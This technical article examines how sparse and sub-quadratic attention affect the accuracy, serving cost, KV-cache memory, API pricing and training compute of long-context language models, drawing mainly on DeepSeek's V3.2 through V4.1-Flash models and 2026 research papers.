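The number of tokens needed doubles when the text gets four times as long, so over this range it grows roughly with the square root of the text's length. If trained models follow the same pattern, a model with a fixed budget, such as the 2,048 tokens in DeepSeek-V3.2, would lose more accuracy as texts get longer.

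### Sparsity with an exact selector

These losses come from both reading too few tokens and reading the wrong ones. In *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) removed the second problem by using a selector that scores every key exactly and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Such a selector saves no scoring work, but it shows how well a sparse model could do with a perfect indexer. They tested 20 models from five families and applied sparsity only during decoding.

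On six hard RULER tasks with 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell from 60 to 38 when it attended to only a fiftieth of the text, while Qwen2.5-72B stayed within 3 points of its dense score. Hybrid models, which also have linear-attention layers, lost almost nothing at any size. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, matched its dense score with only 16 to 32 selected tokens, plus 64 from the start of the text. However, it had already processed the prompt with dense attention, and its linear-attention layers still covered the whole text, so the selected tokens' vectors could contain information from many other places. The result shows that attention can be very sparse during decoding, but not that it can be this sparse while the model processes the prompt.

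For small models, choosing some of the tokens at random recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy at the same sparsity. This supports the argument that the highest-scoring tokens alone can misrepresent the rest, which is the argument behind MagicPIG, the hashing method that samples keys.

Even an exact selector fails when the token budget is too small. In *LOCKS*, Hwang (2026) limited Qwen3-4B to 64 tokens at a time, taken from the pages with the most attention weight. The model solved 56 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but none from the harder AIME 2026 exam. A Llama model with the same budget failed to find the most frequent words in a text. With 512 tokens, Hwang's approximate selector matched dense attention on AIME.

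On real software bugs, the measured loss depends on which problems are counted. Joshi and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B as a coding agent on 114 problems from SWE-bench. It solved 61.4 percent with dense attention, 53.1 percent when attending to a fifth of the text and 51.8 percent when attending to a fiftieth. The researchers emphasize the 58 problems for which all three versions produced a patch that the test could grade. On those, the scores were 77.6, 79.3 and 75.9 percent, respectively.

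But that subset excludes every problem on which a sparse version didn't finish, and sparsity may have caused some of those failures. Each sparse version hit the 250-step limit 11 times, compared with four times for the dense one. Many other runs failed because a server crashed or a container didn't start, which is unrelated to attention quality. Leaving out only those runs gives 66.7, 63.8 and 60.0 percent. With about 100 problems per version, a gap of seven points could still be due to chance.

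Joshi and colleagues also found that models tolerated no more sparsity at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, whereas *The Sparse Frontier* found that they tolerated more at longer lengths. The difference may be due to the exact selector, or to the way *The Sparse Frontier* measured loss, as a share of a dense score that itself falls with length. If a dense model fails the hardest questions first as texts get longer, the questions it still answers are ones a sparse model can also answer.

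### Budgets that adapt to the query

A fixed budget gives every query the same number of tokens, whether it needs ten or ten thousand. *QASparse* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the budget separately for each head and each part of the text. At every 128th position, it computes one query's full attention weights, then goes through the tokens in the order of a ranking shared by all heads and counts how many it takes to reach 95 percent of the weight. It then fits lines to neighboring counts to predict the budgets for the queries in between. Finally, the queries in each head vote on which blocks near the cutoff to keep.

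At 128,000 tokens, one sparse attention method averaged 82.9 on the RULER benchmark across four models, compared with 82.2 for dense attention. ProxyAttn, which sets one budget per head, averaged 81.5, and FlexPrefill averaged 80.2. The first method's attention ran 2.8 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 during prefill, but decoding still used dense attention.

Adaptive budgets don't always help. Nawrot and colleagues found that FlexPrefill did no better than Vertical-Slash, which uses a fixed budget, probably because of attention sinks. If a head puts 95 percent of its weight on the first token, that token alone meets a 95 percent threshold, and the useful tokens can be skipped. But adapting the budget to each head consistently helped the methods that delete tokens.

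Models can also learn the threshold. In *Elastic Threshold Attention* (2026), a model with learned thresholds averaged 88.0 percent on four tasks like those in RULER, compared with 85.0 percent for dense attention. H2O, which deletes tokens to stay within a fixed budget, scored 9.7 percent. The test texts had only 2,048 tokens, so the result mainly shows how badly deletion can fail when a text contains distractors or a task requires two steps.

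### Sparsity learned in training

A model trained with dense attention isn't trained to make its important keys easy to find. Training with sparse attention lets the indexer learn which keys to select, and lets the model adapt to using fewer of them.

In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI tested DeepSeek Sparse Attention on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash. When it trained only the indexer, the RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell from 79.2 with dense attention to 71.4. After it trained the whole model on another 150 billion tokens, the score was 0.35 points below that of dense attention.

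Training also helped fixed patterns, but left a larger gap. Zhipu replaced full attention with sliding-window attention in every other layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, which reduced its score from 75.3 to 6.5. Training on 190 billion tokens raised the score to 44.9. With a search used to select which half of the layers stayed dense, the trained model reached 69.6.

DeepSeek's method lets each query read at most 2,048 tokens, so it can miss information when a query needs more. Zhipu calls the method "lossless by construction" because every token stays available, but this limit makes that claim too strong. In GLM-5, the sparse version matched or beat the dense one on three of four tests at 128,000 tokens. On the fourth, HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different documents, the sparse version scored 63.0 and the dense one 66.3.

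Accuracy also depends on how the selector is trained. *SAS* (2026) compares two selectors of the same design in Qwen3-4B, one trained to imitate dense attention and one trained on next-token prediction. With 2,048 tokens to read, the selector trained on next-token prediction scored 13 points higher on the AIME 2024 exam. With 4,096 tokens, it scored 71.7, against 71.3 for dense attention.

Training with sparse attention from the start doesn't seem to harm the rest of the model. Lai and colleagues found that the version of their MiniMax test model trained this way had the best results on many math and long-context retrieval tests. The models in *DashAttention* (2026) were trained with sparse attention and then run with dense attention. At three sizes, they averaged 33.8, 37.0 and 48.7 on the long-context test HELMET, compared with 32.5, 37.4 and 47.7 for models that used dense attention throughout.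 In *HySparse2* (2026), however, the model with full attention in every layer was still the strongest, though a model with only five full-attention layers came close.

Training can't help with a task that the architecture can't do. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) proves such a limit for a task that combines aggregation and retrieval. The text contains a table of N random bits, followed by several groups of random bits. Whether a group has an odd or even number of ones determines one binary digit of an address, and the answer is the table entry at that address. Ding suggests that debugging a large program is similar, because the model first has to work out from many files which function is at fault and then read that function.

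Two layers of dense attention can always solve this task, one to count and one to look up the entry. Ding proves, without assuming an unproven conjecture, that a sparse model with L layers does hardly better than guessing on long inputs if k, the number of tokens each query reads, grows more slowly than N^(1/(L−1)) by a factor of some power of N. Ding also shows that a sparse model can solve the task perfectly when k^(L−1) is larger than N. With k at 2,048, three layers are enough for a table of four million bits, and DeepSeek-V3.2 has 61 layers. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out current models solving this task, though they might not learn to do it.

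Ding nevertheless suggests that sparse attention may be one reason why open models have fallen further behind closed ones. Ding estimates that the gap grew from three months in October 2025 to about six months in late 2026. The timing fits, but Ding acknowledges that the companies also differ in compute and training data, so this is weak evidence.

### Dense models also get worse on long texts

A low score at a million tokens doesn't by itself show that sparse attention failed, because dense models also decline as texts grow. The RULER results of Chen and colleagues show both losses side by side:

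| Model | Dense, 4,000 tokens | Dense, 128,000 tokens | QASparse, 128,000 tokens | FlexPrefill, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 73.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.3 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 84.3 |
| MegaBeam-Mistral-7B | 93.3 | 83.8 | 85.3 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.8 | 82.8 | 82.5 | 80.1 |

On average, the dense models scored 12 points lower on the longer text. FlexPrefill lowered scores by another two points, and QASparse didn't lower them any further. These models are about two years old, but the newer GLM-4.7-Flash shows the same pattern. Its score dropped 14 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens with dense attention, and sparse attention lowered it by only another 0.35.

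One cause of the decline is dilution. Suppose one key scores 10 and all the others score 0. That key gets 85 percent of the attention weight among 4,000 keys, but only 15 percent among 128,000. A sparse method that keeps only that key and 2,047 others raises its share to 91 percent. This is how sparse attention can beat dense attention at retrieval. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (Yang and Li, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, where dropping the low-scoring keys helps when the answer is in one token and hurts when it is an average over many. Yang and Li looked for the same change from helping to hurting in real retrieval and aggregation tasks but didn't find it, so dilution is only part of the explanation.

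Accuracy also falls on long texts because models learn from few examples in which related tokens are hundreds of thousands of positions apart. In *Native Position Reindexing for Sparse Attention*, Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained two sparse versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 on texts of up to 64,000 tokens. The first used ordinary positions, stretched with a standard technique, and its RULER score fell from 74.1 at 64,000 tokens to 15.2 at 512,000. The second numbered the selected tokens consecutively, as if the skipped text weren't there, and its score fell only from 80.2 to 72.2. Both versions were sparse, so the first one's much larger drop came from how its positions were numbered, although someone who saw only its scores could easily have blamed sparse attention.

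### What equal scores can establish

The best evidence comes from comparing dense-attention and sparse-attention versions of the same model, given the same training. If their scores are equal, sparse attention probably does little harm on that kind of task at that length. Comparisons between different companies' models can't isolate the effect of sparsity. On MRCR at a million tokens, *DeepSeek-V4* reports 83.5 for the sparse V4-Pro, 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But V4-Pro scored only 44.7 without step-by-step reasoning, a difference of 39 points, which is far larger than most of the losses from sparsity.

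Equal scores on short texts are almost no evidence that sparse attention preserves accuracy on long ones. *COBS* (2026) reports an average of 38.2 for dense attention on seven common-sense tests and between 38.0 and 38.6 for the sparse versions. Those questions have at most a few hundred tokens, so the sparse models attended to nearly every token.

A model's average score on RULER can also hide failures. If a model loses 50 points on one of the 13 tasks and nothing on the others, its average falls by less than four points. *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (2026) argues that most RULER tasks amount to finding and copying, and that a large model may make up for retrieval errors that would show in a small one.

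Equal scores for sparse and full attention on a small test don't rule out a small loss of accuracy. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) uses about 100 examples per task and length for RULER and MRCR. If each example is marked right or wrong, a score near 50 percent on 100 examples has a margin of error of about 10 points. On the 503 questions of LongBench v2, the margin is still more than 4 points. Testing sparse and full attention on the same questions narrows the margin, but a loss of one or two points could easily go unnoticed.

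## How does the cost of running a long-context model change?

The money saved by cheaper attention depends on what else the model computes for each token and how many users' contexts fit in a chip's memory. DeepSeek's models are the best test of this because the company publishes their designs and changed their attention three times between September 2025 and September 2026.

### What DeepSeek-V3.2 saved

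DeepSeek converted a dense model, V3.1-Terminus, into V3.2 and changed only the attention architecture, making it sparse, so comparing the two models isolates the effect of sparse attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* estimates the cost of a token at each position in the text from timings of DeepSeek's live service on H800 chips (a version of the H100 made for China), at a rental price of $2 per hour.

The cost estimates for DeepSeek's V3.1 and V3.2 appear only in a chart, which sources read differently. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs* puts the cost of a million tokens, apparently for decode, at $0.60 with V3.1 and $0.10 with V3.2 when the context is 32,000 tokens long, and at $2.30 and $0.30 when it is 128,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the 128,000-token figures imply that one chip generates about 240 tokens per second with V3.1 and 1,850 with V3.2. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* reads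 the chart as showing a ninefold saving in decode at 128,000 tokens and a 3.5-fold saving in prefill. The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent* gives the same saving for prefill but a six- to sevenfold saving for decode.

The average saving over a whole text is smaller than the saving on its last token, because early tokens have little context to skip. Averaged over all positions up to 128,000, the post's figures drop to a factor of three for prefill and seven for decode.

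DeepSeek (2025) cut its API prices by more than half when it released the experimental version of V3.2. According to Pandaily's *DeepSeek’s New Release! API Costs Slashed by Over 50%*, the price of a million uncached input tokens fell from 4 yuan to 2, and the price of a million output tokens fell from 12 yuan to 3. In November 2025, users of OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, sent about eight prompt tokens for every output token they received. With that mix and no cached input, the bill fell by 57 percent.

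The new prices gave users with short prompts the same discount as those with 128,000 tokens of context, although the saving didn't apply at every length. At 128,000 tokens, decode had become seven to nine times cheaper. The old prices hadn't followed costs either. The old output price of twelve yuan, about $1.68, was below the $2.30 cost implied by DeepSeek's chart at 128,000 tokens, so the company probably lost money on its longest texts and made it back on short ones.

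### How V4 and V4.1-Flash cut the arithmetic further

At a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the FLOPs that V3.2 would need to generate a token, and the smaller V4-Flash needs 10 percent, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. DeepSeek weights these FLOPs by numerical precision, so a 16-bit operation counts as two 8-bit operations, and a 4-bit operation counts as half an 8-bit operation.

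A rough count from the published settings reproduces both percentages and shows how the computation is divided. The table gives the count for one new token after a million tokens, in billions of 8-bit-equivalent operations. The V3.2 column is again hypothetical.

| | V3.2 | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the weights | 74 | 98 | 32 |
| Indexer | 1,000 | 61 | 11 |
| Attention to the entries it reads | 70 | 147 | 6 |
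| Total | 1,144 | 306 | 49 |
| Share that grows with the context | 87% | 61% | 21% |

V4-Pro uses more weights per token than V3.2 (49 billion instead of 37 billion), so the 27 percent figure understates its attention savings. The compute used by the indexer and attention together fell by a factor of five. Most of the remaining attention compute came from the layers that merge 128 tokens into one entry and then read all the entries. V4.1-Flash no longer has these layers.

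For V4.1-Flash, the count gives a 27 percent rise in decode FLOPs as the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens, close to the one-quarter increase that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports. The count weights operations by precision, and the indexer's operations get the lowest weight because they use 4-bit numbers. If every operation counted the same, the rise would be about 60 percent. That figure is more relevant on a chip that does 4-bit arithmetic no faster than 8-bit.

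### What is left to save

If V4.1-Flash's decode FLOPs rise from 1 to 1.25 as the context grows to a million tokens, the increase makes up 20 percent of the total at that length (0.25/1.25). A selection method that found the right tokens without any computation could therefore save at most 20 percent of the model's decode arithmetic there.

If the growth stays linear, this share reaches 2.5/3.5, or 71 percent, at ten million tokens. This assumes the model keeps its four full scans and its limit of 512 selected entries. V4.1-Flash accepts only a million tokens, and a version built for ten million might need to read more.

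Prefill needs a separate estimate because the prompt tokens that skip the decoder use 8 billion weights instead of 16 billion, and require three scans of half-length lists instead of all four scans. DeepSeek doesn't report how prefill FLOPs grow, so the last column is estimated with the same kind of count as the table above, averaged over the whole prompt.

| Context length | Most a perfect selector could save in decode | In prefill |
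|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 million | 20% | 14% |
| 10 million | 71% | 62% |

A sub-quadratic indexer would hardly reduce V4.1-Flash's arithmetic at 100,000 tokens, but at ten million it could reduce decode arithmetic by a factor of up to 3.5. Models that still use dense attention have much more to gain.

### Why memory became the bottleneck

After these cuts in arithmetic, DeepSeek says the growing problem is storing and moving the KV cache. Sparse attention does little to solve this because a later token may need entries that the current one skips, so V3.2 stores at least as much as V3.1 did.

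A large cache also raises the cost of serving each user, because fewer users fit in a batch and each read of the weights is shared among fewer of them. The next table shows how many users with a million tokens each would fit on a chip with 40 GB left for caches. The 60-layer example is the dense model whose cache took 246 GB, and the V3.2 and V4 rows are calculated from DeepSeek's published ratios.

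| | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens | Users per 40 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-layer example | 246 KB | 246 GB | 0.2 |
| V3.2 | about 50 KB | 50 GB | 0.8 |
| V4-Pro | about 5 KB | 5 GB | 8 |
| V4-Flash | about 3.6 KB | 3.6 GB | 11 |
| V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.89 GB | 45 |

The cache in V4.1-Flash is 276 times smaller than in the example and 437 times smaller than in DeepSeek's first model, from 2023.

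The estimate that 20 percent is left to save was a share of the arithmetic, but decode time often depends on how many bytes the chip reads. At a million tokens, V4.1-Flash's indexer reads about 170 MB of keys for each new token. That takes an H100 about 0.05 milliseconds, while all the arithmetic for the token would take about 0.03 milliseconds at full speed. On a server full of million-token users, each with different keys, a better selection method might therefore save well over 20 percent of the decode time. In prefill, the share of arithmetic is a better guide to the possible saving.

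### Where the 890 bytes come from

The four Full layers of V4.1-Flash store 2.5 long-range entries per token: half an entry in each of the three encoder layers and one in the decoder layer. Each entry has a vector of 512 numbers, which serves as both key and value, and an indexer key of 128 numbers. At about four bits per number, plus some scale factors, the vector takes 288 bytes and the indexer key takes 68, for a total of 356 bytes per entry. The long-range entries therefore take 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token.

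Starting from the 60-layer example, the savings multiply like this:

| Change | Times smaller | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| 60-layer example, 16-bit numbers | | 245,760 |
| 38 layers with long-range attention instead of 60 | 1.6 | 155,648 |
| One vector of 512 numbers for all heads, as key and value | 4 | 38,912 |
| An indexer key in each entry | 0.8 | 48,640 |
| Sharing: 4 layers store entries and 34 reuse them | 9.5 | 5,120 |
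| Compression: one entry per two tokens in three of the 4 layers | 1.6 | 3,200 |
| Precision: about 4 bits per number | 3.6 | 890 |

Sharing between layers saves the most, but the exact split depends on the order. If compression came before sharing, compression would shrink the cache by a factor of only 1.3 and sharing by 11.6. V4.1-Flash merges fewer tokens into each entry than V4 did, so it probably keeps more detail. Its smaller cache comes from sharing and lower precision instead. DeepSeek prepared the model for the 4-bit cache during training and reports only a marginal loss of quality from it.

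Sparsity makes the cache larger, because the indexer keys take up 19 percent of the 890 bytes, but it reduces reading and arithmetic. If all 38 layers attended to every entry, they would read about 8.4 GB per new token at a million tokens. With the indexer, they read about 0.18 GB, and the model does about 150 times less arithmetic. Shrinking the cache and reducing the reading and arithmetic are both necessary, since a sparse model with a 246 GB cache would still need several chips per user.

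### Storing and moving old prompts

An AI agent, a model that works on a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor, sends its whole history back to the server with every call. Prompt caching avoids recomputing that history each time. The provider saves the KV cache and reuses it whenever a later request begins with exactly the same text, so the model runs prefill only on the new text.

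Fast chip memory is too scarce to hold caches while users are away, so DeepSeek stores them on SSDs and loads them when the user returns. At 10 GB per second, roughly the speed of a fast SSD, a million-token cache takes 25 seconds to load in the 60-layer example and 0.09 seconds in V4.1-Flash.

DeepSeek keeps the long-range entries for at least 72 hours. With V4, nearly half of the stored data was the uncompressed vectors for each layer's window of 128 recent tokens. These are useful for only a few minutes, until the user's next message, so V4.1-Flash keeps them in a small part of the servers' ordinary memory instead. If they have expired by the time the user returns, the model recomputes them from the last 128 tokens. An exact reconstruction would need 128 tokens for every layer, because each layer's window depends on the one below, but DeepSeek found that the shortcut barely affects the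 answers. Dropping these vectors nearly halves the stored data, and the smaller long-range entries reduce it further, to about an eighth of V4-Flash's.

### What prompt caching does to an agent's bill

Suppose an agent makes 100 calls. Each adds 1,500 tokens of tool output and 500 tokens that the model writes, so the history grows to 200,000 tokens. Over the whole task, the agent sends 9.9 million tokens of old history. DeepakNess' *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price* lists DeepSeek's off-peak prices before and after V4.1-Flash replaced V4-Flash, which give these bills in cents:

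| | Tokens | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old history, cached | 9,900,000 | 6.93 | 2.97 |
| New input | 150,000 | 3.30 | 2.25 |
| Output | 50,000 | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Total | | 13.53 | 8.22 |

Without caching, the same task would cost $1.54 at the new prices, 19 times as much. Cached tokens made up half of the bill even at V4-Flash's low price for them. According to DeepSeek's release note for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, cached input often accounts for a large share of what agents cost.

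The bill still grows faster than the number of calls. If an agent makes 200 calls instead of 100, it sends four times as much old history, or 39.8 million tokens, and the total cost rises to 22.4 cents, 2.7 times as much. The quadratic term in the bill comes from charging for the whole history at every call, not from attention. It would remain even with a perfectly linear model unless the provider charged differently or the agent shortened its history.

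Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to cache a prompt for five minutes and twice the normal price to cache it for an hour. Reading the cached prompt usually costs 10 percent of the normal price. Sending a prompt twice within five minutes therefore costs 1.35 times the normal price instead of 2 times, so five-minute caching saves money from the first reuse. One-hour caching saves money from the second. The discount is larger on some of the expensive models, with cached input costing 5 percent of the normal price on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5 percent on Claude Fable 5.1.

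### What long prompts cost in late 2026

The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens. The prices for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI come from *SubQ Savant*, a page by their competitor Subquadratic. DeepSeek's prices are its off-peak rates.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Longest context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 1 million |
| Anthropic Haiku 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.50 | 1 million |
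| Google Gemini Hydrogen | 1.50 | 0.075 | 7.50 | 1 million |
| OpenAI Terra 6.1 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 7.50 | 1 million |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 1 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 1 million |
| SubQ Savant | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 4 million |

At these rates, a new prompt of a million tokens costs between 10 cents and $2.

Extra charges for long prompts used to be normal. In 2025, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but $6 once a prompt exceeded 200,000 tokens, and the output price rose from $15 to $22.50. The higher rate applied to the whole request, so one token over the limit doubled the price of the prompt from $0.60 to $1.20. By June 2026, ModelPricing's *Anthropic Claude API Pricing* listed the full million tokens at standard rates, with no surcharge, from Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onward. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*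 also gave a single rate for V4 up to a million tokens. It is less clear whether OpenAI and Google still charge more for long prompts, because Subquadratic's comparison gives one price per model and doesn't cover surcharges.

A flat rate makes sense for a model like V4.1-Flash, whose millionth token takes only a quarter more arithmetic than an early one. But if most prompts are short, a company can also charge a flat rate for a model that costs much more to run on long prompts, as DeepSeek did with V3.1.

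### Why price is weak evidence of cost

DeepSeek changed the price of V4 several times in 2026 while the model's attention mechanism stayed the same. Within days of the April launch, it cut the price of cached input to a tenth and offered a temporary 75 percent discount on V4-Pro (TechBriefly, 2026). In May it made a 75 percent discount permanent, and at the end of June it announced a surcharge for busy hours (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*).

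The largest price change came in August, when DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Flash's output from $0.28 per million tokens to $1.32 at peak hours, and V4-Pro's from $0.87 to $3.96 (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably", which suggests it had more demand than its chips could serve and was also trying to move work to quieter hours, when it charges half as much.

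V4.1-Flash, released in September, cut prices by 57 percent for cached input, 32 percent for new input and 9 percent for output. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports analysts' estimates of up to 32 percent, which is less than the cut for cached input. The order of the cuts fits the design, which shrank the cache the most, nearly halved the work of prefill, and uses slightly more weights per output token than V4-Flash did (16 billion instead of 13 billion). But the sizes don't match, since the stored cache shrank by a factor of eight and its price by a factor of only 2.3. At peak hours, output still costs $1.20, more than four times what V4-Flash's output cost in July.

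Prices fell for V4-Pro's customers for another reason. TechNode (2026) reports that on September 14 DeepSeek began sending their requests to V4.1-Flash, a smaller model, and charging Flash rates. This cut the off-peak price of output from $1.98 to $0.60.

Other companies' prices also change for reasons unrelated to attention. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent in a single step, in a month when several competitors also cut prices. Subquadratic advertises Savant as 20 times cheaper than Sonnet, which is the ratio of their input prices. If both companies charge a flat rate, the ratio is also 20 for a thousand-token prompt, where attention adds little to the cost, so the difference must come mostly from something else, such as model size, profit margins, or a startup's willingness to lose money to win customers.

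The type of attention used in most closed models is unknown. *DeepSeek tests “sparse attention” to slash AI processing costs* noted in 2025 that Western companies hadn't disclosed how much they use sparse attention. It can't be inferred from their prices, because a flat rate up to a million tokens would be consistent with sparse attention, a hybrid, or dense attention with a high enough margin. Outsiders can learn more by timing the first token at several prompt lengths, but if a provider assigns more chips to longer prompts, the time could grow almost linearly even for a quadratic model.

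## Does cheaper attention reduce the compute needed for training?

Sub-quadratic attention saves little training compute if a model learns mostly from short texts, but much more if it trains on long texts or writes long answers during training. Pretraining, the first stage, teaches the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. In later stages, the model learns from tasks it attempts.

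### Attention's share of pretraining

In a dense model of width d, attention and the weights take equal compute at a length of 12d tokens, so attention's share of the total at length n is n/(n + 12d). Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass for both, so attention's share stays about the same.

The table applies the formula to a model with a width of 8,192 and a hypothetical training schedule that uses long texts only at the end. The last two columns show compute as a multiple of the amount needed to apply the weights to all the training tokens.

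| Text length | Attention's share | Tokens trained at this length | Compute for weights | Compute for attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 65,536 | 40% | 9% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1,048,576 | 91% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whole run | 17% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

If attention required no arithmetic, this run would need 1.2 times less compute. More than half of that reduction would come from the 1 percent of tokens in million-token texts. Cutting attention's arithmetic to a tenth is more realistic and would reduce the run's compute by a factor of 1.18, so a developer with this schedule has little reason to look for a larger cut.

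### DeepSeek's longer schedules

DeepSeek now trains on long sequences much earlier than this. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, training started with sequences of 4,000 tokens and increased to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. V4-Flash used dense attention for the first trillion of its 32 trillion tokens and switched to sparse attention at a length of 64,000, so it seems to have reached that length after about 3 percent of its training. V4-Pro kept dense attention for longer.

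*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a simpler schedule. The model trained on sequences of 64,000 tokens for the first 34 trillion of its 45 trillion training tokens, then on sequences of a million tokens for the remaining 24 percent of pretraining. If the dense example model followed this schedule, attention would take three times as much compute as the weights, and eliminating attention's compute would reduce the total by a factor of 4.1.

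That factor is an upper limit for the example model, because a long sequence can contain many short documents. DeepSeek packs documents together and uses a mask to stop tokens from attending to other documents. If a sequence of 65,536 tokens holds 16 documents of 4,096 tokens each, attention's share of compute is 4 percent instead of 40. Few documents are a million tokens long, so the real saving would be smaller, and it can't be calculated from the schedule alone.

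Dense attention would have required especially large amounts of compute with V4.1-Flash's design. The model applies only 16 billion weights per token, but its 64 attention heads have 512 dimensions each, for a combined width of 32,768. If every query attended to every earlier token, attention would take as much compute as the weights at about 12,000 tokens. With documents that filled each sequence, the whole training schedule would take 26 times as much compute as the weights alone. DeepSeek would be very unlikely to have chosen such a schedule, or such large heads, for a model with dense attention. More efficient attention probably led the company to train on longer texts more than it reduced the compute used for training.

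The sparse design leaves little pretraining compute for cheaper attention to save. Eliminating the indexer's computation would save about 5 to 10 percent of V4.1-Flash's pretraining arithmetic, counting operations as for serving and weighting them by precision. The higher figure assumes that every layer with an indexer scanned the full context throughout pretraining, since DeepSeek introduced the smaller candidate pool only in the last phase. Masking between documents would lower both figures.

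### Long attempts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a software bug, and a program or another model scores the result. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. The model writes each attempt token by token, so the compute needed for training includes the compute used for decode.

The next table shows estimates of this cost for the 60-layer dense model on one H100 running at full speed, assuming that enough attempts run at once to share each read of the weights.

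| Length of the attempt | Reading the KV cache while writing it | Training on it afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 3.7 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 100,000 tokens | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1 million tokens | 10 hours | 55 minutes |

At 100,000 tokens, applying the weights while the model writes adds only 10 seconds. The whole attempt takes 436 seconds of chip time. Without attention it would take 39 seconds, about one-eleventh as long. At 10,000 tokens, removing attention would only halve the time.

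How much this changes total training compute depends on the share used for reinforcement learning, which few developers publish. For V3.2, DeepSeek reported that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, cost more than 10 percent as much as pretraining. Suppose pretraining follows the invented schedule and every reinforcement learning attempt is 100,000 tokens long. Eliminating attention's compute would then reduce the total by a factor of 1.3 if reinforcement learning uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, and by a factor of 2.2 if it uses the same amount.

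*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives no such breakdown for post-training, but calls the slowest attempts a major bottleneck. A few attempts run far longer than the rest, and if the system waits for them, many chips sit idle. DeepSeek now starts new attempts as soon as enough others finish. It also found that raising the maximum length to a million tokens kept improving scores on very long tasks, such as those in Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work.

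More efficient attention shortens only part of an agent's attempt at a task, because the agent also waits for compilers, tests and other tools. Training V4.1-Flash required millions of sandboxes (isolated computing environments) at once, and sparse attention doesn't reduce their cost.

### Attention in estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers often express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed hundreds of past models and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times per year. At this rate, a one-time gain of 1.2 times from attention that needs no compute would equal about two months of progress, and a one-time gain of 4.1 times, the upper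 limit for DeepSeek's schedule, would equal about 16 months.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small transformers with and without various improvements, such as newer activation functions and optimizers. Most of these improvements gave less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, predicted a factor of 21.7, but together they gave only 7.9.

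Two changes gave larger gains at larger scale. One was the move from the LSTM to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this gain at about 77 times at 2017 training budgets and extrapolated it to 352 times at 2023 budgets. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a better split of compute between model size and training data, which contributed a factor of 3.7. All the remaining changes contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the 2023 transformer gain by the other two factors gives about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

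An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a state of fixed size, so its compute grows linearly with the length of the text. The largest gain in this accounting therefore came from replacing a sub-quadratic method with a quadratic one. A method whose compute grows more slowly with length can still need more compute for training if the model learns less from each token.

The exact multipliers are uncertain because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters and the results depend heavily on extrapolation. A conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gives a total gain of 6,930 times for the same period, about twice the figure in the other version. The main conclusion, that the two large changes account for most of the gain, is more robust. It held when they changed the measured difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's scaling exponents by 25 percent in either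 direction.

Changes to the model may also matter less than changes to the data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the newer data gave a 12-fold gain and the newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly short multiple-choice questions, so an improvement that helps only with long texts would barely affect the scores.

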